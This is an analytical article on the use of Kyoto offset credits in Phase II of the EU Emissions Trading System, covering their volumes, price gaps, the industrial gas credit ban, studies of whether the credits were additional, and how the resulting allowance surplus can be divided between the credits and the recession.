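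### How many credits plants used, and when

Nearly half of the credits arrived in the final year. The table shows figures from Stephan and colleagues, in millions. They include Norway and, for 2012, airlines. The shares of emissions are calculated from the verified totals.

| Emissions year | CERs | ERUs | All credits | Share of emissions | Allowance price minus CER price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
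| 2008 | 84 | 0 | 84 | 4% | €4.05 |
| 2009 | 77 | 3 | 81 | 4% | €1.54 |
| 2010 | 117 | 20 | 137 | 7% | €2.06 |
| 2011 | 178 | 76 | 254 | 13% | €3.34 |
| 2012 | 220 | 284 | 504 | 26% | €4.87 |
| Total | 675 | 383 | 1,059 | 11% | |

The use of CERs fell in 2009 and then rose every year, while ERUs went from almost nothing in 2008 to more than half of the credits used for 2012. Carbon Market Watch's *New offset credit data shows record use of dubious carbon credits* (2013) says 2012 was the first year plants used more ERUs than CERs. The same press release says credits made up a third of the units surrendered that year, but 504 million credits are only 26% of 1,951 million tonnes, and the Commission also gives 26%.

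Most of the credits came from a few countries. According to Sandbag's *Help or Hindrance* (2012), China, India and South Korea supplied 407 million of the 456 million CERs that plants surrendered up to 2011. The least developed countries supplied 14,060 CERs. Russia and Ukraine supplied about three-quarters of the ERUs over the same period, and their share of the supply later rose to 90%.

By the time plants had settled their 2012 emissions, they had used about 75% of the international credits allowed in Phase II, according to a Commission press release that Mondo Visione republished. The EU's climate commissioner, Connie Hedegaard, said the imbalance between supply and demand had worsened "in large part due to a record use of international credits".

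### Why companies with spare allowances bought credits

A steelmaker with more allowances than it needed would still buy credits, because they were cheaper than allowances and each one it used freed an allowance to sell or keep.

For example, a steelworks and a power station might each emit 100,000 tonnes in a country with a 10% limit on credits, where an allowance costs €14 and a CER €11. These prices are close to those of 2011, when the average CER cost €11.20, according to Sandbag's *Influx of carbon offset credits adds to pressure on EU's faltering emissions* (2012).

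| | Steelworks | Power station |
|---|---|---|
| Free allowances | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| Credit entitlement | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Without credits | 20,000 allowances spare | 20,000 allowances short |
| With credits | 32,000 allowances spare | 12,000 allowances short |
| Cost of the credits | €132,000 | €88,000 |
| Value of the allowances saved | €168,000 | €112,000 |
| Gain | €36,000 | €24,000 |

Both companies gain €3 per credit. The power station buys fewer allowances, while the steelworks has more to sell or to bank for Phase III. The steelworks makes the larger profit because its generous allocation also gave it a larger entitlement. ERUs were even cheaper, averaging €8.08 in 2011. At €8 each, they would double the gain to €6 per credit.

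Real plants behaved much as in this example. Stephan and colleagues studied the 8,000 installations that surrendered at least one credit in Phase II, and found that a plant's surplus or shortage of allowances explained less than 1% of the variation in how many credits it used. It had no effect on whether a plant used credits at all. The best predictor was the size of the plant's entitlement. ArcelorMittal received far more allowances than it needed but still surrendered 37 million credits during Phase II, most of them for 2011 and 2012.

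Not all installations took the profit. About 70% of them, accounting for 90% of emissions, used at least one credit. The share was 95% among plants that emitted more than 500,000 tonnes a year and 61% among those that emitted less than 50,000 tonnes. *Combining cap-and-trade with offsets* (Trotignon, 2012) suggests that transaction costs held small plants back and that some companies knew little about credits. *How carbon permit markets can lead firms to capture surplus rents* (2023) reports that firms differed widely in how far they exploited the price gap, depending on factors such as how they organised their operations and how closely they were tied to market institutions. Small plants that did take part usually bought credits only once or twice, but they used 95% of their entitlements on average, compared with 86% for the largest plants.

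Companies paid little attention to where a credit came from. Power companies were no more likely than others to choose credits from renewable energy. The cement maker Lafarge ran projects that earned CERs, but none of its 17 plants that used credits surrendered any from those projects. Other companies' plants surrendered about 510,000 of the CERs from Lafarge's projects. Five steel plants in Germany and Poland surrendered around 2 million ERUs from a steelworks in Chelyabinsk, helping to finance a Russian competitor. Stephan and colleagues consider the effect on European competitiveness negligible, because a power company would have bought the same credits if the steelmakers had refused them.

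### Why credits stayed cheaper, and what companies saved

A plant could use credits in place of allowances only up to a limit, called its entitlement. While credits are scarcer than entitlements, plants should bid the price of a credit up to almost that of an allowance. Once credits outnumber entitlements, sellers compete for the unused entitlements, and the price falls towards what buyers outside the EU ETS will pay. Stephan and colleagues attribute the early gap between the two prices mostly to poor information, because some plants did not know they could use credits, and the later gap to the limit.

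Companies saved an estimated €4 billion to €20 billion over the five years by using international credits. The low figure comes from multiplying the number of credits used each year by that year's price gap between allowances and credits. About €2.5 billion of it came from 2012, when both the number of credits and the gap were largest. Power and heat plants saved at least €2.6 billion, steel plants €455 million and cement plants €430 million. The calculation assumes that ERUs cost as much as CERs, but they were cheaper, so the true saving was somewhat larger.

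The low figure assumes that the credits did not affect the allowance price. Without a billion credits, allowances would have been scarcer and more expensive, so companies also saved by paying less for the allowances they bought. Stephan and colleagues used a model of the EU ETS to estimate what allowances would have cost without the credits, and calculated net savings of €20.8 billion.

The €4 billion is a solid minimum. They think the €20 billion is probably closer to the truth, but it is much less certain because it depends on how strongly the allowance price would have responded. The model relies on estimates of the cost of cutting emissions that nobody had validated at such high prices, and the way they extended its results to 2012 probably exaggerates the savings. Other simplifications understate the savings. For instance, the model ignores the roughly 600 million further credits that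 traders expected plants to use.

### Did supply or demand limit the use of credits?

In 2008 and 2009, plants used only about 80 million of the 280 million credits a year that the limits allowed on average. If the price gap made credits profitable from the start, plants should have used their full entitlements as early as they could. Stephan and colleagues conclude that plants were mainly waiting for credits to be issued.

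Credits took only seven months on average to get from the project that earned them to the plant that surrendered them, and this time fell from nine months in 2009 to five in 2013. Use also rose with issuance, the creation of new credits after an auditor confirms a project's emission cuts. According to the European Commission's staff paper, projects received between 123 and 132 million CERs a year from 2008 to 2010, then 320 million in 2011. Plants in the EU surrendered 114 million CERs for 2010 and 177 million for 2011.

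The explanation fits the years up to 2011 better than 2012. By Stephan and colleagues' own estimate, about 560 million credits worldwide had no buyer on 1 May 2013. Plants still had around 350 million of their Phase II entitlements left, so a lack of credits can no longer have been holding them back. Many companies had already bought credits, or contracted to buy them, and could use them later because their entitlements remained valid until 2020.

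The inflow of credits did not depend on the state of the European economy. Developers had started most of the projects years earlier, and the projects' output was unaffected by how much steel or electricity Europe produced. When emissions fell in 2009, plant operators needed fewer allowances but had the same reason as before to buy every credit that came on the market.

### The ban on industrial gas credits

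The cheapest credits came from destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. HFC-23 warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so a factory that destroyed one tonne of it earned thousands of credits. The chemical company DuPont put the cost of destroying it at €0.15 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, while the resulting credit sold for around €11 in 2011. Factories that make adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, also earned credits by destroying nitrous oxide (N2O).

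Such profits raised doubts about whether the credits represented real emission cuts. In November 2010 the Commission proposed to ban both kinds from 1 January 2013, as Carbon Mechanisms' *Industrial gas credits to be banned from the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) reported. That was the earliest date on which the 2009 revision allowed restrictions on types of credit, and the revision also required at least six months' notice.

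Representatives of the national governments approved the ban on 21 January 2011 but let plants use the credits until 30 April 2013, according to Carbon Mechanisms' *EU bans industrial gas credits from the ETS* (2011). The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) then wrote these terms into law. The four extra months let plants use the credits for one more year of compliance, since 30 April was the deadline for surrendering units for 2012 emissions. Owners of these credits now had more than two years to get them into the EU ETS, and a strong reason to do so, because few other buyers wanted them.

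EU ETS plants surrendered almost all the credits issued to projects that destroy HFC-23 and N2O. Stephan and colleagues report that these projects produced 34% of all Kyoto credits up to May 2013 but accounted for 60% of those the plants surrendered. With a total supply of about 2 billion credits, that is roughly 680 million issued and 635 million surrendered.

Timing, as well as the ban, contributed to this high share. Industrial gas projects were among the first to start, so their credits had more time to reach European plants, while hundreds of millions of other credits appeared only at the very end of the period. The 60% may also include some N2O credits that remained legal, because the only N2O credits the ban covered were those from adipic acid production.

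Sandbag also attributed the 2011 rise to companies wanting to use their entitlements before the trading period ended. This is less convincing, because unused entitlements did not expire in 2012, and only the restrictions on particular credits imposed a deadline. Some companies may still have preferred to act early, because the Commission did not adopt the regulation fixing each plant's entitlement up to 2020 until November 2013.

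### The flood of Russian and Ukrainian credits

Between March 2012 and March 2013, Russia and Ukraine issued just over 500 million ERUs, about four times as many as in the previous three years. Industrial gases cannot explain this increase, because they accounted for only 6.4% of the two countries' ERUs.

They had little reason to limit the number of ERUs they issued. A government gives up one of its Kyoto Protocol emission permits for each ERU it issues, and both countries had far more permits than they needed. The Protocol's first period was about to end, and the EU was planning to refuse ERUs that countries outside the EU issued after 2012, unless those countries accepted a new Kyoto target. Plants surrendered 284 million ERUs for 2012, almost four times as many as for 2011. In its press release, the Commission attributed the increase to the coming restrictions.

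The extra credits arrived just as demand ran out, because by mid-2012 most companies already owned or had ordered enough credits to fill their entitlements up to 2020. Until then the price of CERs had moved with the allowance price, but in the second half of the year the two diverged and credit prices collapsed. In June 2013, the introduction to *Drifting toward disaster* (Morris 2013) said they had "crashed to almost zero".

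In 2009, by contrast, CERs had held at about €8 while allowance prices fell, because traders believed that China would not let its projects sell for less. Traders could not keep believing this once there was a surplus of hundreds of millions of credits. The governments that still needed credits for their Kyoto targets were too few to replace thousands of European companies as buyers.

### Why the stricter rules came too late

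When the new rules took effect on 1 May 2013, companies had already surrendered or contracted for most of the credits they would ever be allowed to use. The Commission had hoped to shift demand from industrial gas credits to credits from the poorest countries, but Stephan and colleagues point out that hardly any demand remained.

The rules were also poorly suited to reducing the surplus because they changed which credits a plant could surrender, but not how many. A company that could no longer use an HFC-23 credit could replace it with one from a Chinese dam, at almost no cost after prices collapsed. Banning some types of credit reduces the total only while the other types are scarce. They were scarce until 2011, so an early ban would at least have slowed the inflow, but by 2013 there were 560 million unsold credits.

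In November 2012 the European Commission admitted that the limit on credits had "turned out to be rather generous". It suggested allowing fewer credits or none, but only after 2020. Plants had used 1,059 million of the 1,650 million credits allowed up to 2020, and a law cancelling the remaining 590 million entitlements would have kept up to that many credits out of the market. Stephan and colleagues therefore went too far when they replied to the Commission that tighter limits would have no effect because demand was already saturated. Cancellation would have caused losses for companies that had already bought credits in reliance on the old rules.

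No such law passed, and plants kept using credits. From 2013 they had to exchange the credits for Phase III allowances instead of surrendering them directly. By 30 April 2014 they had exchanged 132.8 million credits, according to Commission figures in Mondo Visione.

The restrictions led companies to use their credits sooner. If plants had used no more credits for 2012 than for 2011, the surplus at the end of Phase II would have been about 250 million smaller, and the unused entitlements would have carried over into Phase III. The European Commission's 2014 impact assessment also links the large inflow at the end of Phase II to the coming restrictions. The EU enlarged the surplus in the short run by giving more than two years' notice of a ban without lowering the overall limit.

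## Did the credits stand for real emission cuts?

Each credit that a plant surrendered added one unit to the surplus, whether or not anyone had cut emissions to earn it. But using the credit left world emissions unchanged only if the cut was real.

Suppose European plants have a cap of 1,000 tonnes and would emit more if they could, and factories abroad emit 500 tonnes. The plants then buy 100 credits from the factories. In the last column, only 40 tonnes of the factories' cuts happened because of the credits.

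| | No credits | 100 credits, all real | 100 credits, 40 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions of European plants | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Emissions of the factories abroad | 500 | 400 | 460 |
| Total emissions | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,560 |
| Units added to the EU market | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If 60 of 100 credits do not stand for real cuts, using all 100 raises world emissions by 60 tonnes. In Phase II, much of the increase was delayed because companies banked many of the allowances that credits had freed. The extra emissions come when someone uses those allowances. If the EU cancelled all 100 freed allowances instead, world emissions would end up 40 tonnes lower than without the credits.

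### How projects earned credits

A project's credits equal its baseline minus its actual emissions, minus any emissions it causes elsewhere. The baseline is an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project, which nobody can observe. For a wind farm, most developers calculate it by multiplying the electricity the farm generates by the average emissions per megawatt-hour of the power stations on the same grid. If that average is 0.9 tonnes, a farm that generates 100,000 megawatt-hours a year earns 90,000 credits a year.

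The calculation makes sense only if the project is additional, meaning that nobody would have built it without the credits. Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016), in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission led by the German Öko-Institut, examined the CDM's four main tests:

- Prior consideration: the developer had credits in mind before deciding to invest. This test mostly works, but it cannot establish additionality by itself.
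- Investment analysis: the project is not profitable enough without credits.
- Barrier analysis: something other than cost, such as unfamiliar technology, stands in the way. Auditors often cannot verify such claims.
- Common practice: similar projects are not already widespread. This is more objective, but the CDM used one definition of "widespread" for very different technologies.

The investment analysis compares a project's rate of return with a benchmark, such as 8%. A wind farm that would return 7.5% without credits and 8.5% with them passes. One that would return 8.2% without credits should fail, but its developer can get below 8% just by forecasting slightly less wind or slightly higher costs. Credits bring in little compared with electricity sales, so small changes in the other assumptions can decide the result. The developer also knows the site far better than the officials and auditors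 who check the application.

If a country already subsidises wind power, its wind farms would be built without the credits, so the credits are not additional. But if the CDM refused credits for that reason, governments would have a motive not to adopt climate policies. Cames and colleagues consider this dilemma unsolvable.

### Why HFC-23 plants made more waste gas

Destroying HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, is usually additional because a factory gains nothing from it except credits. The problem was the baseline, the estimate of how much HFC-23 a factory would have emitted without the credits. At 2011 prices, destroying a tonne of the gas cost around €2,000 and earned about 12,000 credits, worth €132,000, so factories had an incentive to inflate the baseline by producing more of it.

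According to the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2010), a campaign group, the amount of HFC-23 that a factory makes for each tonne of refrigerant depends heavily on its equipment and on how operators run it. For example, a factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year could produce either 200 or 300 tonnes of HFC-23. If it produces 300 tonnes and the rules credit all of it, the factory earns an extra 1.2 million credits, worth about €13 million, for destroying 100 tonnes of gas that it did not need to make.

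Factories responded to this incentive. Two CDM plants made less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits, according to Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. In Russia, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that waste gas rose dramatically at two chemical plants after crediting began in 2008, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. The Russian projects also earned credits for destroying sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even stronger greenhouse gas, and produced up to 85 times the amount expected from standard international estimates.

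Most of the HFC-23 cuts were probably real. Manufacturers in Europe and the United States destroyed the gas at their own expense, but seven or eight Chinese plants without CDM projects still released it into the air, as EIA reported in *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*. Without payment, the Chinese plants in the CDM would probably have released it too, but they would have stopped for a small fraction of what they received.

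The CDM's board eventually tightened the baseline rules. By then there was little demand for credits, and most plants stopped claiming credits before the new rules applied to them.

### Why an ERU could cost its government nothing

JI had a safeguard that the CDM lacked, because a government had to give up one of its Kyoto permits for each ERU it issued. These permits, called Assigned Amount Units, cover one tonne each.

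Suppose a country has 1,000 units and would emit 1,000 tonnes. It issues 100 ERUs, but only 40 of them represent real cuts. Its emissions fall to 960 tonnes and it has 900 units left, so it must cut another 60 tonnes or buy units from someone else. ERUs that don't represent real cuts therefore hurt the country that issues them but do not raise world emissions.

If the country instead has 1,000 units but would emit only 700 tonnes, the same transaction leaves it with 900 units and emissions of 660 tonnes. It loses only the chance to sell some spare units, and nobody makes up for the 60 tonnes. Russia and Ukraine were in this position because their targets were based on emissions in 1990, before Soviet industry collapsed.

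Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) report in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, a Stockholm Environment Institute working paper, that about 95% of all ERUs came from countries with large numbers of spare units. They drew a random sample of 60 projects, chosen to reflect the mix of countries, types and sizes, and used public documents to judge whether each project's claim to be additional was plausible. Projects with implausible claims had produced 73% of the sample's ERUs, and those with questionable claims another 12%.

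Judgements about whether the credits stood for real cuts are admittedly subjective, but some of the evidence is hard to dismiss. The largest group of projects, which received 26% of all ERUs, dug coal out of Ukrainian waste heaps or put out fires in them. Almost all of these projects registered in 2012 but had started at least four years earlier. Their baselines implied that they had produced around 30% of Ukraine's coal output.

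Few people had a reason to object to bad credits. Host governments approved 97% of ERUs under their own rules, without international review, and project developers chose and paid their auditors. Still, a surplus of spare units did not always lead to bad credits. Poland also had a large surplus, yet 70% of its ERUs came from project types that Kollmuss and colleagues rated highly, compared with 97% in Germany, which had no such surplus.

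Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that JI may have raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes, which is close to 95% of 73% of the 872 million ERUs issued. They estimate the damage to the EU ETS at about 400 million tonnes, but this covers 560 million ERUs used by April 2015. Scaled down to the 383 million ERUs used for Phase II, the estimate is about 270 million tonnes.

### Wind farms and dams

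Cames and colleagues rated each type of CDM project on how likely its emission cuts were to be additional and not overstated. They applied these ratings to the credits that existing projects could produce from 2013 to 2020. The likelihood was low for 85% of projects and 73% of potential credits, and high for 2% of projects and 7% of potential credits. Wind and hydropower made up 87% of the low-rated credits.

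These percentages do not describe the credits that plants surrendered in Phase II, which came mainly from industrial gas projects. Stephan and colleagues report that wind supplied only 3% of Kyoto credits from 2008 to 2012. Projects whose only income is from credits are the most likely to be additional. They made up about two-thirds of the CDM's portfolio in 2007 but less than a quarter of its potential supply for 2013–2020.

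The most careful test of whether the CDM could pick out additional projects comes from India. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, compiled data on 1,346 wind farms, 476 of them in the CDM. They looked for CDM farms that were larger, windier and closer to the grid than a farm built in the same state and year without CDM support. If the worse farm was profitable without credits, the better one should have been too.

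A 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi in Gujarat received CDM support in 2011. That same year, a developer completed a 7.5-megawatt wind farm ten miles away at Surajbari without CDM support, although the site had less wind and was three miles farther from a substation.

They found 257 such cases, which accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind farms. If companies used all of those credits to emit more, world emissions rose by 28 million tonnes. The true share of farms that would have been built anyway is probably higher, because the method only identifies farms that were clearly better than one built without a subsidy. Choosing farms by lottery would have given fewer credits to these obvious cases.

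The result could be wrong if some unsubsidised farms had advantages missing from the data, such as cheap land, but it held up when Calel and colleagues compared only farms in the same village. They calculate that a hidden factor could overturn it only if that factor almost perfectly predicted which farms the CDM subsidised. A stronger objection is that CDM money may have helped the whole industry grow. For that to cancel out the damage, each credit from the remaining farms would have to represent 2.12 tonnes of real cuts.

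Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies covering a wider range of projects. They estimated that less than 16% of the 972 million credits earned by the 2,346 projects represented real cuts. The share was 68% for HFC-23 projects, 16% for SF6, 11% for efficient cookstoves and zero for Chinese wind farms.

The estimate of zero real emission cuts from CDM wind farms goes further than its evidence supports. It rests on a study that found no statistically significant sign that these wind farms were less profitable than others, which doesn't show that none of them needed the money from credits. The overall figure of 16% is a poor guide to Phase II because it includes many forest credits, which the EU ETS never accepted.

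Efficiency projects in factories can fail to cut emissions even when they would not have happened without the credits. In *Paying to pollute* (VoxDev, 2025), Chen, Ryan and Xu compare Chinese manufacturers that had CDM projects with similar firms that did not. Emissions at the CDM firms rose by 49% over four years, although the firms had forecast a fall of 20%.

Emissions at firms taking part in the CDM rose 49%, but an estimated 70% of that rise occurred because fast-growing firms were more likely to take part. Those firms would have grown anyway, so the CDM caused only part of the increase. The other 30% came from firms that became more efficient and used the savings to expand production.

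### The case for credits

In a letter about the 2016 study, IETA (2017), a trade association for companies in carbon markets, argued that the CDM's benefits "have far outweighed its shortcomings" and that it had steadily improved. Cames and colleagues agree that the CDM brought money, technology and expertise to developing countries. But they dispute that it improved, because although some rules became stricter, the mix of projects shifted towards power and the board began to approve some technologies automatically.

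European companies saved at least €4 billion in Phase II by using offset credits. Those savings are a benefit of trade only when the credits stand for real cuts made more cheaply. Otherwise, companies save money because nobody makes the cuts. The finance argument has a similar weakness. Calel and colleagues report that the CDM supported over $90 billion of renewable energy investment, but that figure includes the full cost of wind farms that developers would have built anyway.

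Some projects kept cutting emissions after credit prices collapsed. A survey of 1,310 CDM projects in NewClimate Institute's *Impacts of the Clean Development Mechanism* (2015) found some that were still running but no longer issuing credits. If those cuts were additional, they lowered world emissions, because nobody in Europe could use them to emit more. But a wind farm costs little to run once built, so its continued operation doesn't show whether credits paid for it. In an analysis, the Öko-Institut expected renewable power projects to continue without credits, but saw a moderate risk that projects capturing methane from coal mines would stop.

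The case for the credits holds for projects with little or no income besides credits. The best examples remove N2O at nitric acid plants. Kollmuss and colleagues rated these projects highly in Joint Implementation (JI) because most of those in Western Europe used strict baselines. The case also holds for projects that capture methane from landfills and coal mines, though they may overstate their cuts. It holds only partly for HFC-23 destruction, where most of the cuts were real but cost far too much. The case is weak for large wind farms, dams and Ukrainian coal heaps.

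### A rough estimate for Phase II

No evaluation covers exactly the credits that companies used in Phase II, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. About 635 million of the 1,059 million credits came from industrial gases. If 68% of those were real, as for HFC-23, that makes about 430 million. Most of the other 424 million were ERUs from Russia and Ukraine. Applying to all 424 million the 27% share that Kollmuss and colleagues did not judge implausible adds about 115 million.

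On these assumptions, around half of the credits stood for real emission cuts. The other half will have raised world emissions by some 500 million tonnes once companies have used all the allowances those credits freed. This estimate could easily be off by 100 million tonnes or more in either direction. The 68% comes from a handful of HFC-23 plants, and nobody has measured N2O projects in the same way.

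## How much of the surplus was due to each cause?

By the end of Phase II, plants had used 1,048 million credits and the surplus stood at 1,742 million allowances. Dividing the first number by the second attributes 60% of the surplus to credits. Several well-known estimates use this method, but it is misleading because, if the economy had grown as forecasters expected, more than half of those credits would probably have replaced emission cuts inside the EU rather than added to the surplus.

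### Who blames what

In its November 2012 market report, the European Commission called the economic crisis the major cause of lower emissions and credits "a major driver" of the surplus. It estimated that without credits, the surplus in 2020 would be only about a quarter of the roughly 2 billion allowances it expected, which implies that credits would account for about 1.5 billion.

A press release from the same day, Carbon Market Watch's *International offsets undermine European climate goals* (2012), attributes "three quarters or more" of the surplus to credits. That share follows from the Commission's estimate, which was only for 2020, but the press release also applies it to the surplus at the time. Plants still had years to use more credits. By the end of 2011, the credits used came to 57% of the surplus.

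Hermann and Matthes put the surplus at 947 million allowances at the end of 2011 in their 2012 report for the Öko-Institut, *Strengthening the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme and Raising Climate Ambition*. They attributed 556 million to international credits and the remaining 400 million or so mainly to the economic crisis.

Sandbag's *ETS S.O.S* (2009) also blamed the cap, arguing that weak caps and the recession would together leave plants with more allowances than they needed. It pointed out that credits could add supply when demand was too high, but nothing could reduce supply when demand fell. In *Losing the lead*, Morris asked the EU to withdraw 2.2 billion allowances to make up for the demand lost up to 2020, and another 900 million because governments had given industry too many.

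A year later, Morris argued that the surplus was only a symptom. In 2008, analysts had expected the EU ETS to require 2.8 billion tonnes of cuts by 2020, on top of those from renewable energy and efficiency policies. By 2013, forecasts of emissions over the same period had fallen by 3.5 billion tonnes. This left the cap about 700 million tonnes above what plants were forecast to emit with no carbon price. The calculation does not include credits, which Morris treats as having made the problem worse.

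De Perthuis and Trotignon (2013), in *Governance of CO2 markets*, spread the blame over weak regulation, overlap with other policies and the crisis.

### Were the credits part of the plan?

There is decent evidence that the EU had planned for the credits and that only the recession came as a surprise. When the European Commission proposed its climate package for 2020, it projected an allowance price of about €30, assuming plants would use all the credits they were allowed.

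In December 2007, the private analysis firm IDEAcarbon also forecast that plants would be short of 206 million allowances a year from 2008 to 2012, according to Energy Risk's *44% drop in EU ETS shortfall predicted*. That makes 1,030 million over five years, almost exactly the number of credits they went on to use. If the forecast had been right, the credits would have covered the shortage and left almost no surplus.

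But an expected event can still be a cause. A family that books an expensive holiday and then loses one of its two incomes is short of money because of both, although only the lost income was a surprise. The €30 projection is also weaker evidence for Phase II than it looks, because the Commission made it after ruling on the Phase II caps.

In 2010 the European Commission projected a surplus of up to 2,325 million allowances at the end of 2012, of which 1,600 million would come from credits if plants used as many as the limit allowed. Plants used about 85% of their Phase II credits for the years 2010 to 2012, after the slump in emissions. By then the EU knew about the recession and knew that the credits were entering a market with too many allowances, but it left the limit unchanged.

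### What subtraction assumes

At the end of 2011, the surplus was 955 million allowances. It would have been 406 million if plants had used no credits and everything else had stayed the same. This comparison is useful to a regulator, who can restrict credits but cannot prevent recessions.

This method does not divide the surplus fairly between the two causes, because it takes the recession as given. It counts every credit as one extra surplus allowance and attributes the rest of the surplus to the recession. This can produce odd results for individual years, as the table shows. The figures, in millions, are from the Commission up to 2011 and from CDC Climat for 2012.

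| End of year | Surplus | Credits used since 2008 | Credits as a share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −24 | 82 | No surplus |
| 2009 | 220 | 163 | 74% |
| 2010 | 505 | 297 | 59% |
| 2011 | 955 | 549 | 57% |
| 2012 | 1,742 | 1,048 | 60% |

The market moved into surplus in 2009 because emissions fell sharply, yet subtraction attributes 74% of that year's surplus to credits. In 2008, plants had emitted 106 million tonnes more than governments had issued allowances for. Much of the fall in emissions closed that gap, and subtraction leaves this part out of the recession's share.

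Over a longer period, the subtraction method can produce shares above 100%. Hermann and Matthes projected a surplus of 1,422 million allowances in 2020 and total credit use of 1,622 million. Without the credits, plants would be 200 million allowances short. Credits would therefore account for 114% of the surplus, and the worst recession in decades for a negative share.

Removing the recession first is equally valid. Deutsche Bank forecast in 2008 that Phase II emissions would be 10,992 million tonnes, and plants had 10,403 million allowances and 1,048 million credits to cover them. That would have left a surplus of 459 million. On this calculation, the recession caused the other 1,283 million, or 74% of the total surplus. Removing the credits first gives them a 60% share, so the two shares add up to 134%.

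### Why the causes interact

The shares add up to more than 100% because part of the surplus required both causes and is counted under each. While the cap is tight, using a credit lets that plant or another avoid a cut, so emissions in Europe rise and no allowance is left over. Once demand has fallen so far that no plant needs to cut emissions, each further credit frees an allowance that no plant needs, which adds to the surplus.

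A fall in emissions first makes planned cuts unnecessary, and produces a surplus only once no planned cuts remain. If credits have already made all those cuts unnecessary, the whole fall becomes surplus.

In an illustrative example, governments issue 10 billion allowances, and plants may use 1 billion credits. Without a carbon price, plants would emit 10.8 billion tonnes in a normal economy and 9.5 billion tonnes in a recession.

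| | Allowances and credits | Emissions without a carbon price | Unused permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | 10 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Recession alone | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Credits alone | 11 | 10.8 | 0.2 |
| Both | 11 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

Without the recession or the credits, plants would be 0.8 short of permits and would have to cut their emissions by that much. The number of unused permits cannot fall below zero, because plants must cover everything they emit. If each cause had acted alone, the unused permits from the two cases would add up to 0.7, but together the causes leave 1.5. The extra 0.8 equals the cuts that plants no longer have to make.

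How much each cause appears to add depends on which one comes first:

| Order | Added by the recession | Added by credits |
|---|---|---|
| Recession first, then credits | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Credits first, then recession | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a group's gains among its members. Each cause's share is the surplus it would have produced alone, plus half of the 0.8 that required both causes. The recession's share is 0.9 and the credits' share is 0.6, which add up to the full 1.5.

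Splitting the joint effect equally is a reasonable convention when there is no better reason to count one cause first, but the data don't require it. Someone who sees the credits as a normal part of the system and the recession as an outside shock could count the credits first and attribute 1.3 of the 1.5 to the recession.

### The same calculation with Phase II figures

The real numbers resemble the example. If emissions without the recession would have matched Deutsche Bank's forecast, the surplus would have been zero with neither cause, 694 million allowances with the recession alone, 459 million with credits alone and 1,742 million with both. Averaging each cause's effect with and without the other gives 988 million for the recession and 754 million for credits, or 57% and 43% of the surplus.

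This calculation assumes that plants would have used the same 1,048 million credits without the recession. That is a fair approximation, since Stephan and colleagues found that plants used credits whether or not they were short of allowances.

The choice of baseline matters more. IDEAcarbon's forecast of a shortage of 1,030 million allowances implies higher emissions without the recession than Deutsche Bank's forecast does, so it gives the recession a larger share of the surplus. But any other causes of the gap between forecast and actual emissions reduce that share. In *One billion tonnes of CO2 avoided since 2005 in Europe*, Gloaguen and Alberola (2013) attributed about half of the avoided emissions to energy and climate policies and half to the economy. They measured avoided emissions from 2005 and against a different baseline, so applying their split to Deutsche Bank's gap is only a rough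 test. With three causes, the average is taken over all six possible orders.

| Assumption | Recession | Credits | Other causes of lower emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAcarbon's forecast, whole gap due to the recession | 1,209 | 533 | 0 |
| Deutsche Bank's forecast, whole gap due to the recession | 988 | 754 | 0 |
| Deutsche Bank's forecast, half of the gap due to the recession | 445 | 852 | 445 |

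Figures are in millions of allowances, and each row adds up to 1,742. The credits' share ranges from 31% to 49%. The recession's share ranges from 26% to 69% because it is very uncertain what emissions would have been without it.

The recession contributed more to the surplus than the credits did only if it cut emissions by more than 1,048 million tonnes, the amount the credits covered. With Deutsche Bank's forecast, the recession would have to explain more than four-fifths of the gap, which is possible but far from certain. Carbon Market Watch's figure of three-quarters for the credits' share is too high on any of these assumptions, but it would also be wrong to treat the credits as a minor addition to a surplus created by the recession.

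The same figures partly support Sandbag's complaint about the cap. Even if Deutsche Bank had been right, plants would have used far more credits than they needed to meet the cap. The cap was tight on its own, but not once the credits were added. Calling the cap too high rather than the credit limit too generous is largely a matter of preference, because lowering either by one unit would have removed one surplus allowance.

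Morris had a good reason to separate the surplus caused by credits from the surplus caused by the recession, though. If a credit represents a real emissions cut abroad, the allowance it frees reflects early action, unlike an allowance left over because a factory closed. Cancelling both in the same way would penalise companies for acting early. This argument depends on the credits representing real cuts, and roughly half of the credits used in Phase II probably did not.

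### What the calculation leaves out

The averages ignore how firms respond to carbon prices. Deutsche Bank's forecast estimates what plants would emit if carbon cost nothing. Without the credits, allowances would have cost more, and some plants would have cut their emissions further. If plants in the illustrative example would have cut 0.2 more in a recession without credits, the recession alone would leave 0.7 unused permits instead of 0.5, and the averages would change to 1.0 for the recession and 0.5 for credits. Removing a billion credits would therefore have reduced the surplus by less than a billion. Similarly, without the recession, a higher carbon price would have led plants to cut more than the forecast suggests, which reduces the recession's share.

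The calculation also leaves out banking, since it assumes that plants would have ended Phase II with no spare allowances if there had been no recession and no offset credits. They would still have wanted some, because the cap was due to fall every year from 2013 and power companies needed allowances for hedging. The European Commission accepts in its 2014 impact assessment that a carbon market works well with a certain surplus as a buffer. If companies would have held 300 million allowances anyway, neither the recession nor the credits caused that part of the surplus.

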